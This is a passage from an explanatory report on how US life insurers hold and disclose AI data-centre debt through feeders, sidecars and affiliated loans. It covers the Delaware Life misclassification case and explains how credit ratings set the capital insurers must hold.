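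Apollo was lending as well as arranging the financing. One of its partners credited the "scale and flexibility of Apollo's balance sheet", and most of the assets on that balance sheet are Athene's. Athene is therefore a likely lender, although the announcement mentions it only in a standard description of Apollo's business.

Critics of this model argue that a manager that owns an insurer will use it to hold loans that earn the manager fees. Suppose Larkfield had such an owner. The owner arranges a $1 billion loan to a developer and charges the developer 1%, or $10 million. It places $600 million of the loan with Larkfield, which pays it 0.3% a year, or $1.8 million, to manage the holding. Then the developer defaults, and lenders recover 70 cents on the dollar. The owner keeps its fees, but Larkfield, which it owns, loses $180 million, many times what the fees brought in.

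That is the argument for what Athene calls "skin in the game". An outside manager, by contrast, has many clients and risks only its fee. The argument is good as long as Larkfield's surplus can absorb the losses. But the owner cannot lose more than its stake in Larkfield, so the less surplus an insurer has, the less its owner has to lose from a risky loan.

Athene says it makes its own investment decisions. In Apollo's *Private Equity Owned?* (2026), Mike Downing, who has sat on Athene's investment committee for nearly a decade, denied that Apollo pushes assets into the insurer and pointed to Athene's own investment guidelines. Outside investors provide a more independent check. If they freely buy half of a loan on the same terms, Athene probably did not overpay for its half. Across 15 investment-grade private deals that Athene lists as affiliated under US insurance rules, outsiders took 26%,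 so this check is weaker than the Intel deal alone would suggest.

### Rated note feeders and collateral loans

An insurer can also invest in a fund that lends to many borrowers. An ordinary stake in a fund is equity, so the insurer gets a share of whatever the fund earns but no promised interest. A *rated note feeder* turns most of that stake into debt. Shamos and Milam (2026), partners at the law firm Akin Gump who favour the structure, explain how it works in *How Rated Note Feeders Help Insurers Tap Private Credit*.

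The fund's sponsor sets up a separate company or partnership, the feeder, whose only investment is a stake in the fund. The feeder sells insurers several layers of notes and a layer of equity, and a rating agency rates the notes. The feeder invests the money in the fund, which lends it to companies such as data-centre developers. The borrowers' payments return through the fund to the feeder, which pays the noteholders in order of rank and gives the equity holders what is left. The fund's manager typically charges its usual fee, the rating agency charges for the rating, and a bank often looks after the collateral.

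Apollo sells a similarly layered product called AMAPS, which holds debt from more than 600 borrowers. According to Athene's *Asset Portfolio Compendium* (2026), its typical structure is 75% notes rated A, 10% rated BBB, 5% rated BB and 10% equity. In a $1 billion package with those proportions, hypothetical losses would be divided among the layers as follows.

| Loss on the underlying loans | Equity loses | BB notes lose | BBB notes lose | A notes lose |
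|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $80 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $200 million | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $350 million | $100 million | $50 million | $100 million | $100 million |

An insurer that owns only the A notes loses nothing in a 20% loss. However, Shamos and Milam report that insurers often buy a "vertical strip", which is a share of every layer, including equity. An insurer that bought the entire strip would lose the full $200 million in the second row, just as if it had invested in the fund directly, but it would have to hold less capital. By Shamos and Milam's figures, the rules require 30% against a fund stake but generally less than 2% against investment-grade notes. The NAIC worries that feeders can repackage equity-like risk in this way without reducing it.

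The two lawyers say that buying only the notes is becoming more common. This gives the insurer protection at the expense of whoever buys the equity.

Feeders also have a timing problem, which could matter for construction loans. A fund may ask its investors for money over three to five years, while buyers of notes usually want to invest all of theirs within about two. If the fund asks the feeder for cash after the noteholders' commitments have ended, the feeder might default even though no developer has missed a payment. Sponsors try to prevent this by matching the two schedules in advance. In October, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* that Moody's sees the credit risk in feeders as untested.

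A simpler route is a *collateral loan*, in which the insurer lends money and takes other investments as security. If Larkfield lends $60 million against a $100 million stake in a data-centre fund, the stake's owner bears the first $40 million of losses, so the loan stays fully covered unless the stake loses more than 40% of its value. Larkfield earns interest, and the fund's manager collects its fees as before.

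Most of the protection comes from lending much less than the collateral is worth. Athene's largest loan to an investment manager against a pool of assets is $2.1 billion, about 15% of the pool's value. Another, of $0.4 billion, is roughly 50% to 65% of its collateral's value and supports *warehouses*, which hold loans until a manager has enough to package and sell. A warehouse could fill up with data-centre loans while the insurer recorded only a loan to a fund.

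Some insurers lend heavily to funds in their own group. Rosanes cites a March 2026 analysis in which such loans made up about a fifth of investments at some insurers with ties to alternative asset managers, which specialise in private markets. Outsiders have to examine the funds' holdings to find out how much those insurers depend on AI infrastructure debt.

### Bermuda reinsurers and sidecars

The debt may also be held by a reinsurer, a separate company that takes over some of an insurer's obligations, along with assets to pay for them. A *sidecar* is a reinsurer that outside investors fund to take on part of an insurer's annuity business. Many sidecars are in Bermuda.

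Suppose Larkfield sells $5 billion of annuities and passes $4 billion of the obligation, along with $4 billion in cash, to a sidecar. Outside investors add $300 million as a cushion. The sidecar's asset manager invests the $4.3 billion for a fee, and some of the money might go to data-centre developers. Larkfield typically receives a commission for the business it passed on, and the outside investors get what remains after the sidecar meets its obligations.

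If the sidecar then loses $200 million, its investors bear the whole loss. If it loses $500 million, they lose their entire $300 million and the sidecar is $200 million short. Larkfield sold the annuities, so it still owes its customers the full amount and has to cover the shortfall from its own surplus.

Reinsurance appeals to Larkfield because it lets the insurer grow without raising as much capital. If Larkfield transfers $4 billion of assets with the obligations, its remaining assets are about 12.6 times surplus, instead of a little over 13. An insurer can also reinsure with a Bermuda company in its own group, but the risk stays in the group if that company has no outside investors.

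Insurers' use of sidecars has grown along with annuity sales. The reserves they had ceded, or passed, to sidecars rose to over $90 billion in 2025, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best (Willard, 2026, *Reserves ceded to life & annuity sidecars increased to over $90bn*). Athene alone attributes $95 billion of its invested assets to the outside investors' share of its two sidecars. Other insurers have sidecars too, so AM Best must be counting differently, perhaps more narrowly, and the full amount is probably larger than its figure.

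The research firm ALIRT credits Bermuda reinsurers and sidecars with a significant part of the US life insurance sector's growth (Willard, 2026, *Bermuda reinsurers and sidecars drive US life insurance sector's expansion*). Bermuda's sidecar market has quadrupled since 2021, and most sidecars there do not disclose which assets back their obligations (Rosanes, 2026, *Private credit backs your clients' annuities, but disclosure is thin*).

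AI infrastructure debt is therefore hardest to find in sidecars. The $90 billion measures annuity obligations, and all, some or none of the assets backing them could be in data centres. *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* (Berry, 2026) raises the further concern that moving obligations to offshore reinsurers and subsidiaries makes it harder for state regulators to see whether insurers have set aside enough to pay claims.

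### How far insurers have moved into private assets

US life insurers held $807 billion of private illiquid bonds at the end of 2025, according to Moody's. That was 20% of the industry's $4 trillion of fixed-income investments, up from 18% a year earlier. Bloomberg's *US Life Insurers Held $807 Billion of Highly Illiquid Credit* (2026) explains that the total covers securities with a private letter rating, those without a formal rating from an outside firm, and those that cannot be valued from observable market prices.

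The holdings are concentrated in the largest insurers. According to Reinsurance News, the ten largest hold 44% of the $807 billion but only 24% of the industry's fixed-income investments. These holdings therefore make up roughly 37% of those ten companies' fixed-income portfolios, compared with about 15% for other insurers. The British bank Barclays measured a different category, private credit, and found that life insurers' holdings grew by more than 20% in 2025, according to Insurance Business' *US life insurers' private credit push is creating liquidity and concentration risks*.

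The share of an insurer's portfolio that counts as private credit depends heavily on the definition, so defenders and critics can cite very different figures for the same balance sheet. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, notes that insurers do not report private credit as a separate class in their annual statements, so researchers must decide what to include. Athene gives three figures for its own portfolio. Private credit is 0.4% of its assets if the term means loans to companies with weak ratings, 20% if it also includes privately sold corporate and asset-backed debt, and 63% if it also includes mortgages, 144A bonds and most other assets a bank might own.

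Privately owned insurers' share of the industry's assets also rose, from 2.5% to nearly 20% in 14 years. The category is disputed, because Apollo is a listed company and objects when people call Athene "private equity owned". Sales figures are less open to this dispute. Rosanes reports that annuity platforms backed by alternative asset managers made more than 40% of the top 20 insurers' sales of fixed indexed annuities by the end of 2025. These annuities pay interest linked to a market index and protect the customer's original money from market falls. Americans bought $127.9 billion of them that year, out of record annuity sales of $461 billion.

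Older insurers have done the same, some by hiring managers and others by building their own teams. On the 20% definition, Athene puts the average for itself and nine large competitors at 26%, with only one competitor below Athene. Athene chose the comparison, and the definition leaves out some of the structured debt in which it invests more than its peers. Still, the figures suggest that the move into private debt extends beyond insurers owned by asset managers.

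### Why insurers choose these assets

Asset managers say long-dated loans suit insurers' long-dated obligations, and ICLE makes the same argument for private credit in general. For 90% of Athene's obligations, customers either cannot withdraw their money or would usually pay a charge to do so.

Athene also expects extra yield for holding debt that is hard to sell. In April 2026, private investment-grade loans to companies yielded 2 to 3 percentage points more than Treasuries, by Athene's figures, while public BBB bonds yielded 1.05 points more. Across its portfolio, Athene aims for an extra 0.3 to 0.4 points without extra credit risk. On $387 billion of assets, that is $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion a year, some of which goes to investors in its sidecars.

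The argument about long-dated obligations is weaker for some AI debt. Athene's obligations have an average life of seven years, but some annuities last for decades, so a 24-year Hyperion bond can fit in such a portfolio. The xAI notes, however, mature in five years. An insurer could find plenty of ordinary five-year bonds, so yield must explain most of the notes' appeal.

Critics think fees and capital rules explain insurers' private lending better than the extra yield does. Private loans take more work to arrange than public bonds, and managers charge more for them. Insurers can also hold much less capital against a fund stake when it is repackaged as rated notes. On this view, the insurer's owner gains from a loan even when the extra yield only just compensates for the extra risk.

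The best evidence for the capital argument comes from *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a Columbia Business School paper. *Private Credit* (2026), a reply that disputes the paper's importance, summarises its figures. Insurers' privately rated debt grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12.2% of their bond portfolios. In 2021 the NAIC changed its capital charges for bonds, and insurers more exposed to the change increased their share of privately rated debt more than others did. If insurers cared only about matching their obligations, the change should have had little effect on that share.

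However, that effect was concentrated in high-yield debt, and most of insurers' private bonds have investment-grade ratings. The finding therefore supports the critics on the riskiest part of the portfolio but is much weaker evidence about the rest. Rosanes reports in *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* that KBRA, a rating agency, also disputes the paper's methods.

Managers can point to small losses. From 2021 to 2025 Athene wrote down an average of 0.11% of its fixed-income investments a year, compared with 0.12% for a group of other insurers. Those years did not include a deep recession, and most AI infrastructure debt is too new to have had much time to default. The record is reasonable evidence about the credit Athene bought in the past, but not yet about whether lenders to data centres are charging enough for the risk.

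Both explanations can be true of the same loan. A five-year note at 7.375% may suit an annuity writer and also earn its parent a fee. It is harder to tell whether the insurer would have bought the note from an unrelated seller if no capital rule had favoured it.

### Banks that buy insurance on AI loans

Headlines about banks turning to "insurers" over data-centre debt refer to default protection on the banks' own loans, not to life insurers holding the debt. In October 2026 Barclays was in exploratory talks to get such protection on more than $10 billion of loans for AI infrastructure, according to Claims Journal's *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (2026). It wanted insurers to take more than half of the credit risk on some of the loans. *Marsh Says Fed Should Ease Up on Banks That Insure AI Loans* (Duarte and Johnson, 2026) reported in November that HSBC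 had explored a similar deal.

In a credit insurance deal, the bank makes the loan and keeps it. It pays the insurer a premium, and the insurer pays an agreed percentage of any loss if the borrower defaults. A broker such as Marsh arranges the deal for a commission. If the insurer covers 60% of a $500 million loan that eventually loses $100 million, it pays $60 million and the bank bears the other $40 million. The insurer owns no AI infrastructure debt, but it takes on much of the same risk as a lender.

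The sellers are mainly property and casualty insurers and specialist credit insurers, including syndicates at Lloyd's of London. US life insurers are generally not licensed to sell this insurance, so claims on Barclays's policies would be paid from other companies' capital, not from the general accounts that back annuities. Some groups own both kinds of insurer, and the parent could lose money through both, but a life insurer's surplus is legally separate from that of its sister companies.

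Several credit insurers were near or at their limits for data centres, according to a survey that the insurance broker Willis published in May. US banks also have less reason to buy credit insurance because it does not reduce the capital they must hold, though Marsh is lobbying regulators to change that. A bank that cannot insure its data-centre loans and wants to keep lending may sell some of them, and life insurers and their asset managers are among the likely buyers.

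## Which insurers hold it, and how exposure is measured

Life insurers report their investments to state regulators every year, but the forms have no heading for AI data-centre debt. They sort assets by legal type, such as bonds, mortgage loans and stocks, and money lent to a data centre can appear under several types. To get a total, someone has to list data-centre borrowers and look for them in each insurer's holdings.

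In October 2026 Barclays put life insurers' share of public data-centre credit at about 15%, and at up to 85% of some individual deals. It also put Athene's holdings of digital infrastructure at 105% of the company's surplus. These figures come from a news aggregator's summary of Barclays's research, which lacks the definitions an outsider would need to check them, so they are rough indications at best. Barclays also lends in this market, and Insurance Journal reported that it was seeking default protection on its own AI loans that same month. The bank therefore has good information about who is buying the debt, but also an interest in how risky it looks.

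### Shares of the debt

The 15% and 85% are shares of what borrowers owe, so they show how much data-centre developers rely on life insurers for money. But an insurer could own most of a small bond and lose only a small part of its portfolio if the bond defaulted.

"Public" credit presumably means traded bonds, which would exclude the private loans that life insurers are most used to buying. Life insurers' share of all data-centre debt could therefore be higher or lower than 15%.

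If Barclays' 15% applied to the Fed's estimate of $1.1 trillion of public debt for advanced computing, it would come to about $165 billion. Life insurers held $6.1 trillion of cash and investments at the end of 2025, according to *U.S. Insurance Industry's Cash and Invested Assets Grow to $9.6 Trillion*, by NAIC analysts Wong and Vento (2026), so $165 billion would be 2.7% of their assets. Barclays more likely counted a narrower group of bonds, such as those repaid from data-centre rents, in which case the amount would be much smaller.

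The 85% share is an extreme, since most deals must be well below it if the overall share is 15%. Insurers tend to prefer long bonds with investment-grade ratings, so a deal they dominate is not necessarily a bad one. The concentration would matter if they all wanted to sell after the same bad news, because few other holders would know the deal well enough to buy. It would also matter to the developer, who might have trouble refinancing if insurers lost interest.

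### Athene's 105%

Insurers buy most of their investments with money they owe to policyholders, so large holdings often exceed surplus. A figure above 100% therefore doesn't mean that Athene has invested more than it owns.

Life insurers had a combined surplus of $540.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to the NAIC's *Macroprudential Risk Dashboard* (2026), a draft review of risks to the industry. The table compares Wong and Vento's figures for life insurers' main investments with that surplus.

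| Life insurers' holdings, end of 2025 | Amount | Share of assets | Share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $4.0 trillion | 66% | 740% |
| Mortgage loans | $833 billion | 14% | 154% |
| Other long-term investments, including fund stakes | $415 billion | 7% | 77% |
| Common stocks | $245 billion | 4% | 45% |

The industry's mortgage loans equal 154% of surplus, which few people would take as a sign that it is about to fail. Athene's 105% for digital infrastructure stands out because that category is much narrower. It depends heavily on a few large technology and phone companies, while mortgages are spread across flats, offices, shops and warehouses all over the country.

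The ratio also depends on how much surplus an insurer has. Life insurers' assets are about 11.3 times their surplus. If that were true of Athene, its digital infrastructure holdings, at 105% of surplus, would be about 9% of its assets. If its assets were 20 times its surplus, the same holdings would be about 5%.

Athene has more than one insurance company, so a ratio for its main US insurer could differ a lot from a ratio for the whole group. Reinsurance also makes exposure harder to measure, because under a common arrangement called *modified coinsurance*, an insurer passes the gains and losses on a block of annuities to a reinsurer but keeps the assets on its own books. If some of Athene's digital infrastructure backs annuities it shares with its sidecars this way, the sidecars' investors would bear part of any loss, but Athene would still report the whole holding in its filings.

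If the category behind the Barclays figure includes towers and cables, as it usually does, Athene's data-centre holdings may be well under 105% of surplus. But the category may exclude ordinary bonds from Microsoft or Alphabet, and possibly loans secured on AI chips. Athene's AI infrastructure debt could therefore be smaller or larger than the Barclays figure.

### Three ratios for one insurer

Suppose Larkfield Life has $100 billion of assets, including $5 billion of AI infrastructure debt, and $8 billion of surplus. The debt consists of $3 billion of hyperscalers' ordinary bonds, $1 billion of SPV bonds repaid from lease payments, and $1 billion of loans to developers. Larkfield's exposure could be reported as either 5% of its assets or 62.5% of its surplus.

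| Larkfield's holding | Share of the deal | Share of assets | Share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $340 million of a $400 million developer loan | 85% | 0.34% | 4.25% |
| $600 million of a $12 billion SPV bond | 5% | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| All AI infrastructure debt, $5 billion | Not applicable | 5% | 62.5% |

Larkfield owns nearly all of the developer loan and only a small share of the SPV bond, yet it has more money in the bond. The share of the deal is therefore the least useful column for judging Larkfield's risk. The share of assets shows how much of the company's investment income depends on this debt. The share of surplus is the best starting point for judging whether the company could absorb a loss, because it compares the holding with the money available to cover losses.

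The 5% and 62.5% figures measure exposure, not expected losses. Larkfield would lose 62.5% of its surplus only if every borrower, including the hyperscalers, stopped paying and lenders recovered nothing. A 10% loss on the $5 billion would be $500 million, or 6.25% of surplus and 0.5% of assets.

The surplus ratio can also change when the amount of AI debt doesn't. If Larkfield lost $2 billion on office mortgages, its surplus would fall to $6 billion and its AI debt would rise from 62.5% to 83% of surplus. If its owners put in $2 billion instead, the ratio would fall to 50%. A year-on-year rise may therefore reflect more lending, a smaller surplus, or both.

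An insurer's holdings can also understate how much it has agreed to lend, because developers often draw construction money in stages. If Larkfield has promised developers another $1 billion that they have not yet drawn, its exposure is $6 billion, or 75% of surplus. The NAIC notes that insurers report such commitments in their annual statements but do not separately identify those for private credit; commitments to data centres would be even harder to pick out.

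Two insurers with the same ratio may also face very different risks. Larkfield's $5 billion is mostly in hyperscalers' bonds, while another insurer with the same total might have it all in half-built projects whose tenants have no credit rating. The ratio treats these holdings alike, so it is useful for deciding which insurers to examine first but can't rank them by risk.

### What is known about individual insurers

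Athene is the only insurer for which the Barclays summary gives a ratio. For others, the published categories are usually too broad to calculate one. The rating agency AM Best (2026) wrote in June that, because data centres need so much capital, insurers "may have exposure on the asset side" through private credit and other financing arrangements, but it gave no figure.

MetLife (2026), in the appendix to its sustainability report, includes data centres in its infrastructure investments, along with airports, ports, roads, railways, stadiums, courthouses, telecoms and water. Readers therefore cannot tell from the infrastructure total how much MetLife lends to data centres.

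Security Benefit, an annuity company in Todd Boehly's Eldridge Industries, holds about 25% of its invested assets in collateral loans, according to Moody's figures cited in *Walter fallout tests state annuity regulators* (Cohen, 2026). As of December 2024, it held about 47% of all such loans in the life industry. Because collateral loans are secured on other investments, these figures do not show which industries those investments are in, or whether they include data centres.

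Analysts can count exposure more precisely when they have a list of borrowers. S&P Global has done such a count for business development companies, lending funds that also appear on the Fed's list of investors in riskier data-centre debt. It found that insurers of all kinds held $32.9 billion of these companies' securities at the end of 2025. One group of life insurers held $7.06 billion at the end of March 2026, or 2.39% of its cash and investments. Athene was reducing its exposure, cutting its holdings in Blue Owl Credit Income Corp. and eight other funds while adding to six.

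S&P Global cautions that a holding can shrink without a sale, because a bond may have matured or the borrower may have repaid it early. The same would apply to a count of data-centre bonds. These totals don't measure AI infrastructure debt, because the funds lend to companies in many industries. But they do show that outsiders who know the issuers' names can track a type of debt insurer by insurer.

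Data-centre issuers often have names unrelated to the project or its tenant. A search for "Meta" in an insurer's filing could miss the Hyperion bonds, issued by Beignet Investor LLC, and the El Paso bonds, issued by Sopaipilla. A full count needs an up-to-date list of such issuers and the tenants and guarantors behind each one.

### Why even private credit is hard to count

Regulators face the same problem with private credit, a much larger and older category. The NAIC's draft review says private credit is challenging to define and measure, but that it "appears to be a significant risk" on any definition. The table compares several measures of private credit at the end of 2025. The last two rows count debt with a private letter rating, which a rating agency gives only to the investors in a deal.

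| What the figure counts | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Privately placed bonds, under the NAIC's broad classification | 48.4% | Life insurers' bonds |
| Private placement bonds, in a separate S&P count | 23.4% | Life insurers' bonds |
| Private illiquid bonds, as Moody's counts them | 20% | Life insurers' fixed-income investments |
| Debt with private letter ratings, in the Columbia paper | 12.2% | Insurers' bonds |
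| Debt with private letter ratings, in the NAIC's review | About 8% | All US insurers' bonds |

The first two figures both come from S&P's market-research arm. Rosanes reports 48.4%, up from 37.4% five years earlier, and S&P Global (2026) reports 23.4%, up from 18.3% in 2021. Bonds sold to institutions under Rule 144A probably explain much of the gap between the two figures. The share is growing by either measure, but critics and defenders of the industry could each cite the figure that suits them.

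The last two figures may describe nearly the same debt and differ mostly because they are shares of different totals. The Columbia paper found $481 billion of privately rated debt, which is 12% of the $4.0 trillion of bonds that life insurers own but 8.4% of the $5.7 trillion that all US insurers own.

Life insurers' filings also changed in 2025, when the NAIC introduced a stricter definition of a bond. Insurers must now classify investments by economic substance instead of legal form. Rosanes reports that life insurers moved nearly $15.4 billion out of the main bond schedule as a result, and that Lincoln National accounted for more than a quarter of it. An insurer's reported bond holdings could therefore fall from one year to the next even if it sold nothing.

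The new forms divide bonds into two groups. About 73% of life insurers' bonds are debts that an issuer repays from its own resources, and 27% are securities repaid from a pool of assets. A Microsoft bond belongs in the first group and a security backed by data-centre rents in the second, so neither group shows AI infrastructure debt separately.

### Holdings outside the bond list

Counting only bonds would miss any mortgage a life insurer has made directly on a data centre, because that loan is classified with the industry's $833 billion of mortgage loans. It would also miss stakes in funds that lend to developers.

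An insurer may also own debt through a subsidiary. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes an inconsistency in the rules for an "investment subsidiary", a company that an insurer sets up mainly to own and manage investments for it. The accounting guidance dropped the term in 2005, but the instructions for insurers' annual statements still use it. The NAIC's accounting working group returned to the question in August 2025. If Larkfield moved its developer loans into such a subsidiary, its list of investments might show the subsidiary instead of the developers.

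Assets transferred to a reinsurer are harder to track. The NAIC reports that the reserves US insurers have passed to offshore reinsurers rose by 16%, or $110 billion, in 2025, which implies a total close to $800 billion. Bermuda accounts for about 46% of the credit life insurers take for reserves passed to reinsurers. Some of the assets backing these reserves stay on US insurers' books under arrangements such as modified coinsurance, but those that have moved to Bermuda no longer appear among the US insurer's own investments.

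Leaving out subsidiaries, mortgages and offshore assets makes the total for data-centre debt too low, while including towers and cables makes it too high.

### Delaware Life's correction

Insurers can badly misstate even the exposures they must report. Delaware Life, an annuity company, had told regulators that about $1.4 billion of its invested assets, or 3%, involved parties related to its owner's other businesses. Cohen reports that the company has since corrected this figure to over $17 billion, or at least 39% of its investments at year-end 2025.

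The Delaware Life case concerns affiliated loans rather than AI infrastructure debt. An affiliated investment is an asset issued by, or dependent on, a company under the same control as the insurer. Delaware Life's affiliated loans could have paid for almost anything, so the correction does not show how much it has lent to data centres.

Mark Walter, chief executive of the investment firm Guggenheim Partners, owns Delaware Life and a smaller insurer, Clear Spring Life and Annuity. The two insurers said in filings on 26 June 2026 that federal prosecutors in Manhattan had asked why they had not disclosed that billions of dollars of their private credit backed other parts of Walter's business. More than $20 billion of loans at the two insurers should have been labelled as affiliated but were not, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*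 (2026).

Walter and the companies deny wrongdoing and say that no fraud occurred. Rajbhandari and Mider (2026) reported in *Warren Presses Insurance Watchdogs for Answers on Wall Street Influence* that nobody had accused Walter of wrongdoing as of mid-September, and Walter's holding company said no one had been harmed. Cohen reported that the FBI, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the US attorney's office in Manhattan were investigating as of 17 November.

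In October, Bloomberg reported that Dan Towriss, the chief executive of both insurers, had told prosecutors he had not known that the firms had lent more than $20 billion to Walter's other businesses. If that account is right, an outsider reading the filings had little chance of discovering the loans.

The correction changed how Delaware Life classified its loans but did not by itself reduce their value, so the increase from $1.4 billion to $17 billion is not a $15.6 billion loss. Still, an insurer can lose business over doubts about its investments long before any borrower defaults. S&P Global Ratings kept Delaware Life's A- rating but changed the outlook to negative, meaning a downgrade had become more likely. In late August two banks, Truist and Fifth Third, paused sales of its products.

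Affiliated loans deserve attention because trouble in one part of a group can spread to the rest. Normally an insurer that loses money can ask its owner for more capital. If the loss comes from loans to the owner's other companies, the owner may be short of money at the same moment. Other details that Cohen gives make this more relevant to Delaware Life:

- Two of its three largest investments involve Walter's affiliates.
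- About 80% of the $6.3 billion of affiliated loans with reported ratings had a rating of BBB or lower. That leaves more than $10 billion of affiliated investments outside the sample.
- In 2025 it had used 97% of what it could borrow from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a network that lends to insurers against collateral. Traditional life insurers had used about 40%.

None of this shows that the affiliated loans are bad. BBB is still investment grade, and borrowers may repay every dollar.

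Delaware Life's first figure was too low by a factor of about 12, even though regulators define that category and require insurers to report it. AI infrastructure debt has no official definition and is not labelled in the filings, so a reported total for one insurer deserves at least as much caution.

### Affiliated investments across the industry

US life insurers reported $321 billion of affiliated investments at the end of 2025, according to NAIC figures that Cohen cites. That is about 5% of their cash and investments, or 59% of their surplus. As at Larkfield, the exposure looks far worse when measured against surplus, although the assets are the same.

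The share varies widely between companies. At Delaware Life it is at least 39%, almost eight times the industry average. The company's correction alone would change the industry total by about 5% if the $321 billion does not already include it.

The affiliated label is also a poor measure of how much an insurer has lent to its owner, because it can apply to a vehicle the owner controls even when an unrelated company makes the payments. Suppose Larkfield's owner sets up an SPV that buys AI chips and leases them to a hyperscaler. The SPV's debt is both an affiliated investment and AI infrastructure debt, but the rent comes from the hyperscaler. If Larkfield has $5 billion of AI infrastructure debt and $4 billion of affiliated investments, and $1 billion falls into both categories, the combined total is $8 billion because the overlap should be counted only once.

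Much of the concern is about insurers with private-equity owners, but counts of these insurers vary widely. The NAIC identified 137 at the end of 2024 and 231 a year later. Cohen also quotes an estimate from Sheryl Moore, who runs a market-research firm, that about 25 insurers with private-equity backing have entered the annuity market since around 2012. One group can own many licensed companies, which may explain much of the gap between Moore's estimate and the NAIC's counts. The NAIC may also have widened its definition, given how much its count rose in one year.

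Pete Dziedzic, president of the consultancy Life Insurance Strategies Group, told Cohen that the disclosure failure may be specific to Delaware Life but that other insurers also invest in affiliates. He asks how far insurers can examine such investments themselves and how far their affiliated managers decide for them.

### Senator Warren's letter and the NAIC's reply

On 10 September 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the NAIC's chief executive, Jeffrey Johnston, to ask whether the NAIC was checking if other insurers had done the same as Walter's, and how it would fix any gaps in the rules. According to Rajbhandari and Mider, the letter also raised the possibility of new federal or state safeguards. Sellers (2026), in *Warren presses insurance regulators for answers on private credit ties*, reports that the letter cited a more than tenfold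 jump in one insurer's related-party holdings, which fits Delaware Life's correction.

Warren wrote that life insurers' private credit had grown from $386 billion in 2014 to $849 billion in 2024. Part of this growth comes from insurers having more money to invest. Wong and Vento's figures show that the investments of all US insurers grew by 46% between 2016 and 2024 alone. Warren's total for 2024 is higher than Moody's $807 billion of private illiquid bonds for 2025, even though other measures show private holdings still growing, so the two sources must be counting different things.

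The NAIC replied on 24 September, citing the stricter bond definition, its new ability to challenge private ratings and more detailed reporting of private investments. It argued that these changes were the normal work of a state-based system and did not reveal "an insurance regulatory vacuum" that the federal government needed to fill.

The NAIC also told Warren it knew of no "material instance" in which a private firm had put policyholders' premiums into risky investments and then misclassified or failed to disclose them. That is hard to reconcile with a correction of more than $15 billion that Delaware Life had already made public. The NAIC may have been reserving judgement while prosecutors investigated, or it may not have considered the loans risky. It declined to comment on individual companies and referred questions about Walter's insurers to Delaware's insurance department.

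The NAIC said in its reply that, since 2023, insurers have had to report an asset as affiliated if an affiliate issued it or if it contains an affiliate's obligation, however the deal is structured. This weakens the NAIC's case, because the rule was in force well before the end of 2025 and a missing rule can't explain why Delaware Life's figure was so low. It also raises the more awkward question of why state regulators did not catch it. Dziedzic told Cohen that no regulator looked into the difference between 3% and 40%, but blamed regulators' tools rather than a lack of effort.

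The day before the NAIC replied, Apollo's chief executive, Marc Rowan, criticised Delaware's regulators by name for missing the misclassified loans. Insurance Journal reports that he also warned of states loosening their rules to attract insurers. That warning has some merit, because an insurer can choose where to base itself. But Apollo owns Athene, which competes with Delaware Life for annuity customers, so Rowan has good reason to present the problem as one state's failure rather than a weakness in insurers owned by asset managers.

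The Delaware Life case is the best evidence for Warren's side because, according to the insurers' June filings, federal prosecutors rather than state examiners asked about the loans. It is weaker evidence that a federal insurance regulator would have done better. Federal supervisors also rely heavily on what companies report, and one mislabelled portfolio does not show how common the problem is.

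### What insurers must disclose from year-end 2026

Insurers must report private investments in a new standardised disclosure, starting with their filings for the end of 2026. They normally file annual statements by 1 March, so the first results should arrive in early 2027. Regulators can then compare insurers using one set of categories, which should narrow the gap between estimates such as 48.4% and 23.4%. The NAIC expects to need more, and its draft review recommends further disclosures to help regulators identify private credit.

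The new disclosure will help count only part of an insurer's AI infrastructure debt. It should cover Larkfield's $1 billion of developer loans, though someone would still have to work out which of the private borrowers build data centres. It would not cover Larkfield's $3 billion of hyperscalers' bonds, because those are public. Whether it would cover the $1 billion of SPV bonds depends on how the form treats 144A bonds.

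## Credit ratings and the capital an insurer must hold

State rules have no separate category for AI infrastructure debt. They address its risk mainly by requiring insurers to hold more capital against riskier bonds. For most bonds, regulators rely on a rating agency to judge the risk. If the agency rates a data-centre project's debt too highly, the insurer can hold too little capital against it.

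### From a rating to a capital charge

An agency such as Moody's or KBRA rates the debt. The NAIC converts the rating into an *NAIC designation*, a grade from 1.A for AAA debt to 6 for debt in or near default. Each designation has a percentage charge in the risk-based capital (RBC) formula, which calculates the minimum capital an insurer must hold. The insurer multiplies that charge by the bond's value in its accounts.

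The conversion is automatic for most bonds. A bond with an acceptable rating is *filing exempt*, which means the insurer doesn't have to submit it for assessment by the NAIC's own analysts in the Securities Valuation Office (SVO).

The table applies the charges for ordinary bonds in the NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2026) to $1 billion of data-centre debt, before any adjustment for diversification or tax.

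| Rating | NAIC designation | Charge | Capital for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1.A | 0.158% | $1.6 million |
| A | 1.F | 0.816% | $8.2 million |
| BBB | 2.B | 1.523% | $15.2 million |
| BBB- | 2.C | 2.168% | $21.7 million |
| BB | 3.B | 4.537% | $45.4 million |
| B | 4.B | 9.535% | $95.4 million |
| In or near default | 6 | 30% | $300 million |

On $1 billion of debt, a three-notch cut from A to BBB adds $7 million to the capital charge. A cut of the same size from BBB to BB adds $30 million, which triples the charge, and one from BB to B adds $50 million.

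None of these amounts would cover a default on the whole holding. If Larkfield Life, the invented insurer, lost 30 cents on the dollar on $1 billion of BB debt, its $300 million loss would exceed the $45 million charge. The NAIC bases the charges on a large portfolio in which only some of the bonds default. Its instructions describe 2,000 simulated ten-year runs of a 400-bond portfolio, in which each bond's chance of default depended on its grade and on the economy that year. The charges had to be enough in 92% of the runs for each grade, and in 96% for the whole portfolio.

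As described, that simulation links bond defaults only through the economy. Data-centre projects can also share a tenant or a builder, and they all depend on continued demand for computing. An insurer with many such bonds could therefore see several default together more often than the simulation implies.

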